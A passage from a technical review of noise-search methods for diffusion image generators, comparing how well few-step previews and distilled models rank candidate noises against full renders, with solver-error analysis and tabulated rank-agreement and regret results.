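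A simplified model makes the difference clear. Let u be the coarse numbers, and suppose that the accurate score rises steadily in one direction a, so that A = a·u. The proxy score is

$$P = (a+b)\cdot u + e.$$

Here b is a systematic error that favours some other direction, such as higher contrast in the rough images. The term e is an error with standard deviation s that is unrelated to u. It is fixed for each noise but differs unpredictably from one noise to the next. In the first round, the best five of 10 candidates have an average proxy score 0.74 standard deviations above the mean, so the centre of the search moves on average by

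$$0.74\,\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{|a+b|^2+s^2}}.$$

Random error shortens this move but doesn't change its direction. Systematic error does change the direction, and keeping more candidates would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong one.

For example, two proxies could both have a of length 1 but differ in their errors. The first has only random error, with s = 1. The second has only systematic error, with b also of length 1 and at right angles to a. Both have a correlation of 0.71 with the accurate score on random noises, so measuring that correlation would not distinguish between them. Both also move the search by 0.52 in the right direction in the first round, but the second moves it by 0.52 in the direction of its error as well, and later rounds will push it further that way. If images look worse when the search goes too far in that direction, the accurate score will eventually fall.

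Random error can also cause lasting damage because SES keeps old scores. A candidate stays in the group until five others have beaten its stored score. *Gradient-Free Sampling from Generative Models via Stochastic Bounded Extremum Seeking* (2026) reports that a random search keeping a single best candidate can get stuck when scoring is noisy, because the stored score is partly luck and new candidates cannot beat it. This happened with as few as 32 dimensions. Scoring the stored candidate again doubled the computation per step, and the search still failed at 64 dimensions or more.

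SES averages the five candidates it keeps, so one lucky score should do less harm. But an overrated candidate can still skew the average for many rounds, and rescoring it wouldn't help because a deterministic proxy would give it the same score.

Some evidence supports using many rough scores instead of a few accurate ones. *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (2026) tested related search methods on standard mathematical problems with noisy scores. When noise often changed the ranking, giving uncertain candidates less influence was more efficient than spending evaluations on removing the noise. When the ranking was mostly stable, the extra work often wasn't worthwhile. SES gives its five kept candidates equal weight, so it might benefit from a similar adjustment. But the noise in those tests was random, and reducing the weight of uncertain candidates would not correct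 an error that they all share.

### The test for reward hacking

Ye and colleagues address mainly the over-optimisation that comes from the scoring model. They blame fine patterns for the damage they saw with the gradient method DNO. SES freezes the high frequencies of the noise, which they argue "physically precludes" high-frequency adversarial examples, images whose fine patterns fool the scoring model.

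That claim is too strong. Freezing the high frequencies of the noise probably makes it harder for a search to exploit a scoring model through fine patterns, but it doesn't freeze the high frequencies of the image. A real generator mixes frequencies, and the assumption that it doesn't is only an approximation. The search can also still exploit the scoring model through coarse features. The blank white images that Ramesh and Mardani got when they optimised brightness are an extreme example, since overall brightness is the lowest frequency. SES also sets no limit on how far its coarse numbers can move from ordinary values.

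The experimental evidence comes from a cross-scoring test, in which Ye and colleagues optimised each of the five scores in turn and rated the resulting images on the other four. They report that SES led on the target score and generally did better than the other methods on the rest. This is good evidence that SES does not raise its scores by introducing faults that the other scoring models can detect. It is weaker evidence about faults that all five models miss, since four of them rely on CLIP networks.

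Cross-scoring checks one scoring model against others on the same images, so it can't show whether a proxy chose the wrong noise. Suppose a four-step image shows a well-composed horse, but the 50-step image from the same noise has a dull composition. All five scoring models might rightly give the finished image mediocre scores. Because these scores agree, the test would find no reward hacking, even though the search had missed a much better noise.

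## Three-step previews of a full ODE solve

A shortened ODE solve differs from the full render only because its steps are larger. Ye and colleagues used as few as 10 steps on FLUX. More recent experiments use only three or four and measure rank agreement directly.

### What a large step leaves out

Over a step of length h, the exact solution moves to

$$\mathbf{x}(t-h) = \mathbf{x}(t) - h\,v + \frac{h^2}{2}\,\frac{dv}{dt} - \dots$$

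where dv/dt is the rate at which the velocity changes along the path. The Euler method stops after the second term, so each step makes a local error of about h²/2 times the size of dv/dt. Halving the step cuts the local error to a quarter but doubles the number of steps. The global error, which is the error at the end of the path, therefore falls by about half. It isn't a plain sum of the local errors, because each step starts from the slightly wrong place where the last one ended, and the rest of the path can shrink or magnify the mistake.

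On a straight path with constant speed, dv/dt is zero and a single step is exact. Straighter paths allow larger steps, which is why Ye and colleagues expected 10 steps to be enough for flow-matching models. Getting accurate results in three or four steps is much harder. *Unlocking Few-Step Diffusion for Faithful Previews* (Jia, Liu and Wang, 2026) compared plain four-step images from FLUX.1-dev with 28-step images from the same noises, using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A PSNR of 20 decibels means a typical pixel error of 10 per cent of the brightness range, and 40 decibels means 1 per cent. The four-step images averaged 14.1 decibels, an error of about a fifth of the range.

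Better solvers recover some of the missing terms. Wang and colleagues explain that DDIM, a common deterministic sampler for diffusion models, is the Euler method after a change of variables. DPM-Solver-2 estimates the next term by also running the network near the middle of each step. Multistep solvers estimate it using saved outputs from earlier steps, so they need no extra network passes.

Stronger prompt guidance makes the error larger. With guidance scale s, the sampler follows

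$$v_s = v_{\varnothing} + s\,(v_c - v_{\varnothing}),$$

where v_c is the velocity with the prompt and v_∅ the velocity without it. A scale of 1 leaves v_c unchanged, while 7.5 is a common setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A large s multiplies the difference between the two velocities, and also the rate at which that difference changes, so a step of the same length leaves out more.

In a test in *DPM-Solver++* (2022) with a guidance scale of 8 and 15 evaluations, earlier high-order solvers made worse images than DDIM. Image quality fell as the order rose, probably because those solvers rely on higher derivatives that guidance also amplifies. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) reports that sampling paths are usually smooth at low guidance but can swing back and forth early on when guidance is high and the solver is of high order. In Jia and colleagues' tests on SDXL, the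 similarity between three-step and 60-step DDIM images fell from 18.1 decibels at a guidance scale of 1 to 14.7 at 5 and 13.1 at 9.

### How two noises swap places

A small example shows how larger steps can change a ranking. Suppose an image is a single number x, its brightness, and the velocity is v = x. The exact solution takes a starting noise z to z/e, or about 0.368z. Each Euler step of size h multiplies x by 1 − h, so n equal steps end at z(1 − 1/n)^n. The scoring model gives 10 points for a brightness of 0.5 and deducts a point for every 0.1 away from it. Noise A starts at 1.2 and noise B at 1.8.

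| Steps | Brightness of A | Brightness of B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.356 | 0.533 | 8.56 | 9.67 |
| 10 | 0.418 | 0.628 | 9.18 | 8.72 |
| 50 | 0.437 | 0.656 | 9.37 | 8.44 |

A three-step search would select B, although A ranks first with 50 steps, giving a regret of 0.93. The order of A and B changes between five and six steps.

The solver makes the same proportional error for both noises, making each preview darker than the finished image. A's finished image is already a little too dark to get the highest score and B's is too bright, so the extra darkness lowers A's score and raises B's. A uniform error can change the ranking in this way under any score that peaks at a medium value of brightness, contrast or subject size.

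The example also follows the error formulas fairly closely. Each step in the three-step solve is 17 times as long as in the 50-step solve, and the global error is 19 times as large, at 0.072z compared with 0.0037z.

### Learning where to step

Better-chosen steps can reduce the error. *Learning to Discretize Denoising Diffusion ODEs* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LD3, a method that learns the times at which the solver runs the network. LD3 starts from about 100 images made with many small steps, then adjusts the times by gradient descent until the few-step images resemble them. It works on the global error because, as Tong and colleagues point out, small local errors don't guarantee a good final image. Training takes 5 to 40 minutes on one GPU.

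The choice of times matters a lot. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, one four-step solver had an FID of 266 with evenly spaced times, 35 with a standard uneven schedule and 9.3 with LD3's times. The gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was much smaller, with FID falling from 17.8 to 17.3 at four steps and from 13.8 to 11.8 at seven. Times learned for one solver can work very badly with another. On animal faces, times trained for the Euler method gave an FID of 25 with that method and 231 with DPM-Solver++.

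FID compares whole collections of images, though, while a preview has to match one particular image. LD3's training rule only requires the few-step solver to produce the teacher's image for noise z from some noise close to z, which made training easier and improved FID. The permitted shift is small, at 0.19 for four-step CIFAR-10 images, whose noise arrays have a Euclidean norm of about 55. Still, previews don't need this gain in image quality, and the looser match could reduce rank agreement.

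### ConsistencySolver

In December 2025, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and two universities proposed learning how to combine the network's outputs instead. Write y for the noisy array divided by the strength of the image in it, n for the ratio of noise to image, and ε_i for the network's noise estimate at step i. Their ConsistencySolver computes

$$\mathbf{y}_{i+1} = \mathbf{y}_i + (n_{i+1}-n_i)\sum_{j=1}^{4} w_j\,\epsilon_{i+1-j}.$$

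DDIM is the special case with a weight of 1 on the latest estimate and 0 on the others. An older four-step formula uses fixed weights of 55/24, −59/24, 37/24 and −9/24. ConsistencySolver gets its weights from a small network that takes the start and end times of the step as input, so the weights don't depend on the noise or prompt.

Wang and colleagues trained that network by reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts, which took about 12 hours on an H100. For each prompt and noise sample, they tried 80 random variations of the network's weights and rewarded those whose few-step image had a depth map close to that of the 40-step image. Their results on Stable Diffusion are below, where DINO similarity compares structure and layout.

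| Method | Steps | PSNR | DINO similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 5 | 16.4 | 73.2 | 52.6 |
| Multistep DPM-Solver | 5 | 20.6 | 85.5 | 25.9 |
| ConsistencySolver | 5 | 20.8 | 86.5 | 20.4 |
| Multistep DPM-Solver | 8 | 23.2 | 90.6 | 19.5 |
| ConsistencySolver | 8 | 23.4 | 91.2 | 18.8 |
| LCM (distilled) | 4 | 12.6 | 75.1 | 22.0 |
| DMD2 (distilled) | 1 | 12.1 | 73.8 | 19.9 |

Most of ConsistencySolver's advantage over the best ordinary solver is in FID. Its images match the finished ones only 0.2 decibels better at both five and eight steps. The comparison may slightly disadvantage ConsistencySolver, since Wang and colleagues made the finished 40-step images with Multistep DPM-Solver. The distilled models also have good FIDs, but their images differ far more from the finished ones.

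To measure the time saved, Wang and colleagues had 20 volunteers view images for a prompt one at a time until they found a satisfactory one, with at most 10 attempts. The ordinary workflow used 40 steps for every image, while the preview workflow used eight for each attempt and 40 only for the final render. On three sets of prompts, the preview workflow cut computing time by 42, 43 and 50 per cent, although volunteers needed slightly more attempts.

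The step counts explain why the saving isn't larger. For one set of prompts, 3.55 attempts at 40 steps each take 142 steps, while 3.80 previews and a final render take 70. Someone who likes the first image loses time because they need 48 steps instead of 40, while people who reject many images save the most. When Wang and colleagues allowed 0.3 seconds per attempt for the user to react, the average speed-up on an H100 fell from 1.84× to 1.52×. On a slower M4 chip, it stayed at about 2×.

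This is good evidence that previews save time, but weaker evidence that they predict the finished image. The procedure ends with the final render and doesn't include asking the volunteers whether they still like the result. Approving an image is also easier than finding the best of several similar ones, which is what a search has to do.

### A frozen sampler can reproduce the finished image

Jia and colleagues (September 2026) first tested whether a three-step sampler can make the finished image at all. They froze the weights of four models that generate images without prompts and adjusted only the initial noise, using 200 gradient updates per image, to bring the three-step DDIM image as close as possible to the many-step image from the original noise. Across the four models, average PSNR rose from 14.6–17.0 decibels to 37.4–40.0, so the typical pixel error fell from about 17 per cent of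 the brightness range to just over 1 per cent. On FLUX.1-dev, with four steps and 2,560 updates, PSNR rose from 14.5 to 37.5 decibels, though they tried only four images.

This can't be used as a preview method, since it needs the finished image as its target. It is also less surprising than it looks, because in the four models without prompts the noise has as many numbers as the image has colour values, and Jia and colleagues set no limit on how unusual the noise could become. But it shows that the sampler can produce something better than a blurry image in three steps, and that a well-chosen change to its input could help.

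They then trained two kinds of correction that work without the target. Input correction uses a second network to predict a change Δz to the noise. The program adds Δz, rescales the result to the original length and runs the unchanged three-step sampler. Training pushes the resulting image towards the teacher's image for the original noise, without the slack that LD3 allows. On three image collections, input correction reached 25.9 to 29.1 decibels, compared with 21.0 to 23.8 for LD3 with four steps. Each noise needs its own correction. When the researchers used the direction predicted for a different noise, the image was further from the target than with no correction.

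A correction trained for three steps also works with more steps if the program scales it down. With eight steps on church photographs, the full correction gave 11.5 decibels, and a correction about a twelfth as large gave 29.1.

Trajectory correction adjusts the network and keeps the noise unchanged. Each of the three steps gets its own low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the frozen ones. Training compares only the final images, and the guidance scale is an extra input so that one set of adapters can work at many scales. In a matched test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, trajectory correction reached 23.3 decibels and input correction 20.6, though trajectory correction had three times as many trainable weights. Jia and colleagues used trajectory correction for all their tests with prompts. Like distillation, it trains extra weights to imitate the teacher in a few steps, but it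 uses matched pairs, so each preview has to resemble the finished image from the same noise.

### The selection test

For the main test, Jia and colleagues used 100 prompts kept out of training, with eight noises each. For each prompt, they scored all eight three-step previews, picked the one with the highest score and looked up the accurate score of the 60-step image from the same noise. The scorers were PickScore, ImageReward and the language model GPT-5.6-luna, which graded images from 0 to 100. The table gives rank agreement at each guidance scale, averaged here over the three scorers.

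| Model and sampler | Scale 1 | Scale 3 | Scale 5 | Scale 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, DDIM | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SDXL, DPM-Solver++ | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| SDXL, LD3 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| SDXL, corrected | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| SD 1.5, DDIM | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| SD 1.5, DPM-Solver++ | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
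| SD 1.5, ConsistencySolver | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| SD 1.5, LD3 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| SD 1.5, corrected | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Agreement falls steadily as guidance gets stronger, for every method that shows any agreement to begin with. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Jia and colleagues highlight the corrected sampler's improvement over ConsistencySolver, from 0.30 to 0.39, but LD3 scored slightly higher than ConsistencySolver, at 0.32. At a guidance scale of 1, ConsistencySolver did as well as the corrected sampler. With eight noises for each of 100 prompts, chance can shift an average by about 0.04, so small differences between averages mean little. The corrected sampler's lead at the higher scales is fairly consistent, though.

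The language model's grades probably understate the agreement between previews and finished images. The model graded the two sets in separate conversations, in a random order each time, and it might not rank even identical images the same way twice.

How close a preview is to the full solve in pixels is a poor guide to how well it ranks candidates. Three-step DDIM on SDXL at a scale of 1 reached 18.1 decibels with a rank agreement of 0.03, while DPM-Solver++ at a scale of 3 reached 17.8 decibels with a rank agreement of 0.29. A blurry image can be fairly close to its target on average and still lack the details that distinguish a good candidate from a bad one.

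For ImageReward, the scores of the selected images were as follows, with the regret in brackets.

| Model and sampler | Scale 1 | Scale 3 | Scale 5 | Scale 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, DDIM | −1.20 (1.24) | 0.27 (0.70) | 0.55 (0.60) | 0.65 (0.53) |
| SDXL, DPM-Solver++ | −0.55 (0.59) | 0.47 (0.50) | 0.72 (0.43) | 0.74 (0.44) |
| SDXL, LD3 | −0.33 (0.38) | 0.62 (0.36) | 0.75 (0.40) | 0.85 (0.33) |
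| SDXL, corrected | −0.36 (0.40) | 0.73 (0.25) | 0.93 (0.22) | 0.91 (0.26) |
| SD 1.5, DDIM | −1.02 (1.03) | −0.08 (0.81) | 0.00 (0.87) | 0.13 (0.80) |
| SD 1.5, DPM-Solver++ | −0.57 (0.59) | 0.17 (0.56) | 0.23 (0.64) | 0.37 (0.56) |
| SD 1.5, ConsistencySolver | −0.49 (0.50) | 0.30 (0.44) | 0.26 (0.61) | 0.37 (0.56) |
| SD 1.5, LD3 | −0.58 (0.59) | 0.18 (0.55) | 0.28 (0.59) | 0.35 (0.58) |
| SD 1.5, corrected | −0.57 (0.58) | 0.38 (0.35) | 0.39 (0.48) | 0.52 (0.40) |

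Regret is high at a guidance scale of 1 even though rank agreement is highest there. Without guidance, the eight finished images vary more in quality, so a wrong choice loses more quality. For SDXL, guidance scales of 5 and 7 gave the best delivered images, although their previews were less reliable than at lower scales.

### Selection on FLUX

The FLUX.1-dev test used 512 prompts, with eight noises per prompt, four-step previews and a 28-step final render. Competing methods included TDD-FLUX, a distilled version of FLUX, and two probes that predict an image's score from the network's internal activity after six steps. The last column gives each method's gain over a random choice as a share of the gain from rendering all eight images in full.

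| Method | Total steps | Selected ImageReward | Regret | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28 | 0.948 | 0.416 | 0% |
| Probe-Select | 70 | 0.944 | 0.420 | −1% |
| Diffusion Probe | 70 | 0.973 | 0.391 | 6% |
| ConsistencySolver | 60 | 1.009 | 0.356 | 14% |
| TDD-FLUX | 60 | 1.033 | 0.331 | 20% |
| Corrected previews | 60 | 1.142 | 0.222 | 47% |
| All eight in full | 224 | 1.364 | 0 | 100% |

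The top of the ranking was the same with four other scorers, with shares of 35 to 43 per cent for the corrected previews and 12 to 18 per cent for TDD-FLUX. Jia and colleagues had to adapt ConsistencySolver and both probes to this model themselves, so the original developers might have got better results from them.

A further test on 256 prompts used FLUX.1-schnell, another distilled model, for the previews. Its previews had higher ImageReward scores than the corrected ones, but the finished images chosen using them averaged 0.951, compared with 1.136 for those chosen using the corrected previews. Random choice averaged 0.948 on the larger set of prompts, so schnell's previews were probably almost useless for selection. This fits Kim and Lee's finding that rank agreement is low for distilled models.

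The corrected previews also raised ImageReward's rank agreement on a separate set of 128 prompts, from 0.08 for plain four-step images to 0.36.

### What a rank agreement of 0.4 is worth

An average rank agreement of about 0.4 is a real improvement, but the preview is still a weak selector. Under the normal model, a preview with a rank agreement of 0.30 puts two random noises in the right order 60 per cent of the time, and one with 0.39 does so 63 per cent of the time. On SDXL, the rise from 0.32 to 0.42 increases this share from 61 to 64 per cent.

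Under the same model, using the corrected previews to choose among eight candidates should give an image about 0.57 standard deviations above average on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.62 on SDXL, compared with 1.42 when choosing among eight full renders. Making two full renders and keeping the better one gains 0.56. Eight three-step previews and a 60-step render take 84 steps, about 30 per cent fewer than the 120 needed for two full renders, and the result is similar. The best competing previews gain less than 0.5, so they fall short of two full renders. The corrected previews also fall short of two full renders at a scale of 7.

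The corrected previews compare less favourably on FLUX, because a full render takes only 28 steps. Two full renders take 56 steps and should capture about 40 per cent of the gain from best-of-eight. The corrected previews took 60 steps and captured 40 per cent on average over the five scorers, so two full renders would probably have worked just as well. Jia and colleagues did not test that option. Their equal-budget test used four plain eight-step previews, which reached an ImageReward of 1.057, against 1.136 for the corrected previews.

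The actual selections on SDXL were better than these forecasts. If we treat three-step DDIM as a random choice, since its rank agreement is near zero, the corrected previews captured 50 to 67 per cent of the attainable ImageReward gain, while the normal model predicts 37 to 58 per cent. One possible reason is that bad images fall further below the average than good ones rise above it, so avoiding obvious failures helps even without finding the best candidate. Choosing the better of two full renders would benefit from this too.

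A person choosing by eye can reject all eight previews if they look poor and change the prompt without running a full render, an advantage these calculations don't include.

### A bound on average scores

One theoretical paper looks as if it might guarantee that one sampler's scores carry over to another. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, study models that developers have tuned by reinforcement learning to score higher. Tuning usually relies on a stochastic sampler, because varied images help the model learn, while users usually run the tuned model with a deterministic one. For an ideal untuned model, both samplers produce the same distribution of images. Tuning can break that match, so the paper asks how far apart the average scores can be:

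$$\Delta_\eta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[r(Y_{\text{ODE}})] - \mathbb{E}[r(Y_{\text{SDE}})]\,\big|.$$

Here r is the score, Y_ODE and Y_SDE are images from the deterministic and stochastic samplers, and η is the amount of fresh noise added during tuning, where 1 is the standard level.

The sharpest results are for a toy case in which each image is one normally distributed number and the score is −(x − 1)². If denoising runs for a time T, the gap is at most about 1/(2T) for one standard type of diffusion and e^(−T²)/2 for the other, so it vanishes as T grows. (For the second type, the proof in the appendix supports only the weaker e^(−T²/2)/2.)

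The general result needs three assumptions. The network's output must not change faster than L times the change in its input, its average squared size must stay below some A, and the score must not change faster than L_r times the change in the image. With T set to 1, the bound is then

$$\Delta_\eta \le L_r\,C\,\max\{\eta,\eta^2\}\,\sqrt{1+A}.$$

C depends on the noise schedule and grows exponentially with L, so the bound could be too loose to be useful for a real generator. In another version of the paper, Sheng and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the process pulls neighbouring paths together, and obtain a bound proportional to η. A separate error term accounts for the step size and vanishes as the steps shrink.

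The measured gaps were mostly small. When Sheng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore, the gap in ImageReward fell from 0.160 before tuning to 0.020 after 1,400 training steps, then jumped to 0.564 when training collapsed. The initial gap can't come from tuning, so it is presumably due to the finite number of sampling steps, the guidance and the network's errors.

These results do not bound the regret of a search, because the theorem compares averages over all noises. Two samplers can have the same average score and still rank the noises in unrelated orders.

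## ProxySearch: does a distilled model rank noises as its teacher does?

Jia and colleagues had to train their previews separately for each generator. Most major teachers already come with a distilled model that makes a sharp image in one to four steps, and a search could score those images instead. A sharp image gives the scoring model more detail to judge than a blurry three-step one. But developers train distilled models to make good images quickly, and a model can do that without ranking noises as its teacher does. In November 2026, Kim and Lee measured how closely the two rankings agree.

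### The ranking test

Kim and Lee tested three pairs of models: FLUX.1-schnell with FLUX.1-dev, SD3.5-Large-Turbo with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (SD3.5), and SDXL-Turbo with SDXL. In each pair, the distilled model (the proxy) and the teacher use the same kind of compressed array, so both can start from the same noise. For each of 100 prompts, they drew 32 noises and made two images from each, one with a single step of the proxy and one with the teacher's full 28 or 50 steps. They rated both images with 11 scores and computed the rank agreement for every score and prompt.

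Three of the scores (CLIP score, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor) come from learned models. The other eight are simple statistics calculated from the pixels. Brightness, for example, is the average colour value, contrast is the spread of the grey values, and compressibility is the size of the image as a JPEG file. The table gives the average rank agreement over the 100 prompts. The last column replaces SDXL-Turbo with DMD2, a one-step version of SDXL distilled in a different way.

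| Score | FLUX | SD3.5 | SDXL-Turbo | SDXL, DMD2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Colour temperature | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Compressibility | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Saturation | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Sharpness | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Contrast | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Colourfulness | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Edge density | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
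| CLIP score | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ImageReward | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Aesthetic | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The rank agreement between the distilled model and its teacher is 0.34 to 0.80 for brightness, but never exceeds 0.12 for the three learned scores. Under the normal selection model, an agreement of 0.80 means that the distilled model orders two random noises as its teacher does 80 per cent of the time. This falls to 61 per cent at an agreement of 0.34 and 54 per cent at 0.12, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

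The FLUX results give no sign that the low average hides some prompts on which the proxy ranks the noises well. For the learned scores, rank agreement had a standard deviation of 0.18 to 0.19 across prompts, about what chance alone produces with 32 noises. On SD3.5, the standard deviation was slightly higher for CLIP score and ImageReward, at 0.20, so the true agreement may vary a little between prompts.

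The prompts are the weakest part of this test. Kim and Lee filled five templates with words from short lists, and one resulting prompt was "a bird colored 3 with book 2". A proxy and its teacher might produce different pictures from such a prompt but similar ones from a sensible prompt. The images were also only 512 by 512 pixels, while the main searches in the same paper used 1024 by 1024.

Another of Kim and Lee's experiments suggests that neither problem explains the low agreement. They used ordinary prompts and 1024-pixel images, with a distilled version of the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the proxy. Agreement was 0.82 for brightness, but −0.01 for CLIP score, 0.00 for ImageReward and 0.07 for the aesthetic score. The proxy may have been at a disadvantage, since they ran it for one step and its developers recommend eight.

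### More steps, other proxies and tuned teachers

Giving the proxy four steps instead of one helped very little. On FLUX and SD3.5, agreement on the learned scores rose by at most 0.07 and stayed below 0.16, while agreement on brightness did not change. On SDXL, agreement on brightness fell from 0.34 to 0.27, and agreement on the learned scores stayed near zero. A four-step FLUX image at 1024 pixels also took 2.05 seconds, compared with 0.69 seconds for a one-step image.

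Kim and Lee also compared the rankings of the proxy's one-step and four-step images. On FLUX and SD3.5, agreement between the two rankings was at least 0.99 for brightness but only 0.22 to 0.70 for the learned scores. Learned scores therefore change a lot even when the same distilled model takes only a few more steps. Some of the disagreement with the teacher probably comes from this sensitivity and would remain even if the proxy and teacher were more alike.

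DMD2 shows the same split between brightness and the learned scores as the other three proxies, which all come from adversarial distillation. None of the four comes from consistency distillation, the method behind the four-step model that Ye and colleagues used on SDXL, so their claim that rough images keep the ranking could still be true of that kind of model.

Teachers can also change after distillation, because developers often tune released models by reinforcement learning to earn higher scores. Kim and Lee kept the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium proxy fixed and paired it with two tuned versions of its teacher. Tuning the teacher to draw legible text changed the agreement on each statistic by no more than about 0.06. Tuning it to raise PickScore had a larger effect, lowering agreement on brightness from 0.82 to 0.68 and on saturation from 0.49 to 0.27. Agreement on the learned scores stayed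 close to zero with both versions. The PickScore version had trained on 48 of the 100 test prompts, so the drop might be different on new ones.

### Letting the proxy choose

Rank agreement describes the whole order, but a search only needs a good candidate in first place. Kim and Lee therefore tested selection directly, using the same 100 template prompts with 32 noises each. For each prompt, they picked the noise with the highest proxy score and looked up its accurate score. The FLUX proxy ran for four steps in this test, but they did not record the number of steps for SD3.5.

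On FLUX, choosing by ImageReward raised the average accurate score from 0.239, for the first noise drawn, to 0.460. The best noise in each pool averaged 1.233, which leaves a regret of 0.773. The share of the attainable gain that the proxy recovered is

$$\frac{0.460-0.239}{1.233-0.239} = 0.22.$$

The next table gives this share for every score and model. In the normal selection model the share equals the correlation r, so the last column gives the share predicted from the measured rank agreement. For SD3.5, that column has predictions for one step and for four steps.

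| Model and score | First noise | Proxy's choice | Best of 32 | Share recovered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, CLIP score | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0.356 | 6% | 12% |
| FLUX, ImageReward | 0.239 | 0.460 | 1.233 | 22% | 11% |
| FLUX, aesthetic | 5.377 | 5.376 | 5.452 | −1% | 12% |
| SD3.5, CLIP score | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.397 | 19% | 12–14% |
| SD3.5, ImageReward | −0.005 | 0.338 | 1.194 | 29% | 14–17% |
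| SD3.5, aesthetic | 5.275 | 5.299 | 5.373 | 24% | 5–13% |

With 100 prompts and a single random starting noise, chance can easily shift each share by six or seven percentage points. The FLUX shares average 9 per cent, close to the forecast of 12. The SD3.5 shares average 24 per cent, above the forecast but still less than a quarter of what full renders would gain.

ImageReward did better than forecast on both models. One possible reason is that rank agreement counts every prompt equally, whereas the average gain depends most on prompts whose images vary a lot in quality. For example, if a requested object is missing from half the images, choosing well matters a lot, and even a one-step or four-step image may show whether the object is there.

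The accurate scores fit the normal model well. It predicts that the best of eight noises should achieve 69 per cent of the gain from the best of 32, and the six rows average 69 per cent. So the pools contained much better images than the ones the proxy selected.

The failure mostly wastes computation and does not make the images worse. As the pool grew from one noise to eight and then 32, the accurate ImageReward on FLUX rose from 0.239 to 0.318 and 0.460, while the aesthetic score stayed flat. The choice did not lower the accurate score by more than 0.001 in any of the six rows. The test therefore shows a large regret but no sign of the strong form of Goodhart's law, at least with up to 32 random noises.

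Spending the same time on full renders would work better on FLUX. At 1024 pixels, 32 four-step previews and one full render take about 89 seconds. Three full renders take about 70 seconds, and the best of them should achieve 41 per cent of the gain from the best of 32 under the normal model. The proxy's best result was 22 per cent.

### The same test in other hands

Two other groups have run similar selection tests on FLUX.1-dev with more ordinary prompts. In Jia and colleagues' test, the distilled model TDD-FLUX recovered 20 per cent of the attainable ImageReward gain. *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (Duan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 200 prompts with eight noises each and averaged the results over every group of four. The shares below are comparable with Kim and Lee's because, under the normal model, they don't depend on pool size.

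| Preview | Seconds per preview | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, 2 steps | 0.71 | 0% | 11% |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 2 steps | 0.64 | 10% | 16% |
| Hyper-FLUX, 8 steps | 2.78 | 15% | 21% |
| Decide-then-Render with schnell | 0.68 | 27% | 23% |
| Decide-then-Render | 1.01 | 32% | 31% |

Hyper-FLUX is a distilled version of FLUX.1-dev, trained to follow its teacher's path. It did slightly better than schnell, but its previews took more than four times as long. Differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance with this number of prompts.

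Decide-then-Render is Duan and colleagues' sampler, and it needs no training. It runs FLUX.1-dev for three steps at half the width and height, starting from averages of neighbouring noise values. It then enlarges the result, mixes the original noise back in and finishes with a few steps at full size. In the fourth row, schnell runs those last steps. Schnell alone recovered 10 per cent of the ImageReward gain. When FLUX.1-dev handled the early, small-scale steps, the share rose to 27 per cent in almost the same time. Much of schnell's ranking error therefore seems to arise in the early steps, when the layout forms. The improvement was smaller for PickScore, from 16 to 23 per cent.

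Distilled models are poor at ranking noises by learned scores. The first row shows that on FLUX the simplest alternative with the same number of steps, running the undistilled teacher for two large steps, is no better.

### Where the agreement on brightness comes from

Kim and Lee next asked why brightness carries over from proxy to teacher when the learned scores do not. The noise itself might determine brightness, the first denoising step might set it, or distillation might preserve it in some other way. To distinguish these possibilities, they generated images from 12 prompts in the GenEval benchmark at 1024 pixels, using the same 32 noises for every prompt and model.

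Averages of the raw noise values showed no reliable positive agreement with any statistic of the finished images. A single step of the undistilled teacher did much better. The table compares its rank agreement with the full teacher to that of a single step of the distilled proxy.

| Statistic | FLUX, teacher | FLUX, proxy | SD3.5, teacher | SD3.5, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
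| Saturation | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Contrast | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Colour temperature | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Compressibility | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Sharpness | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Colourfulness | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Edge density | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

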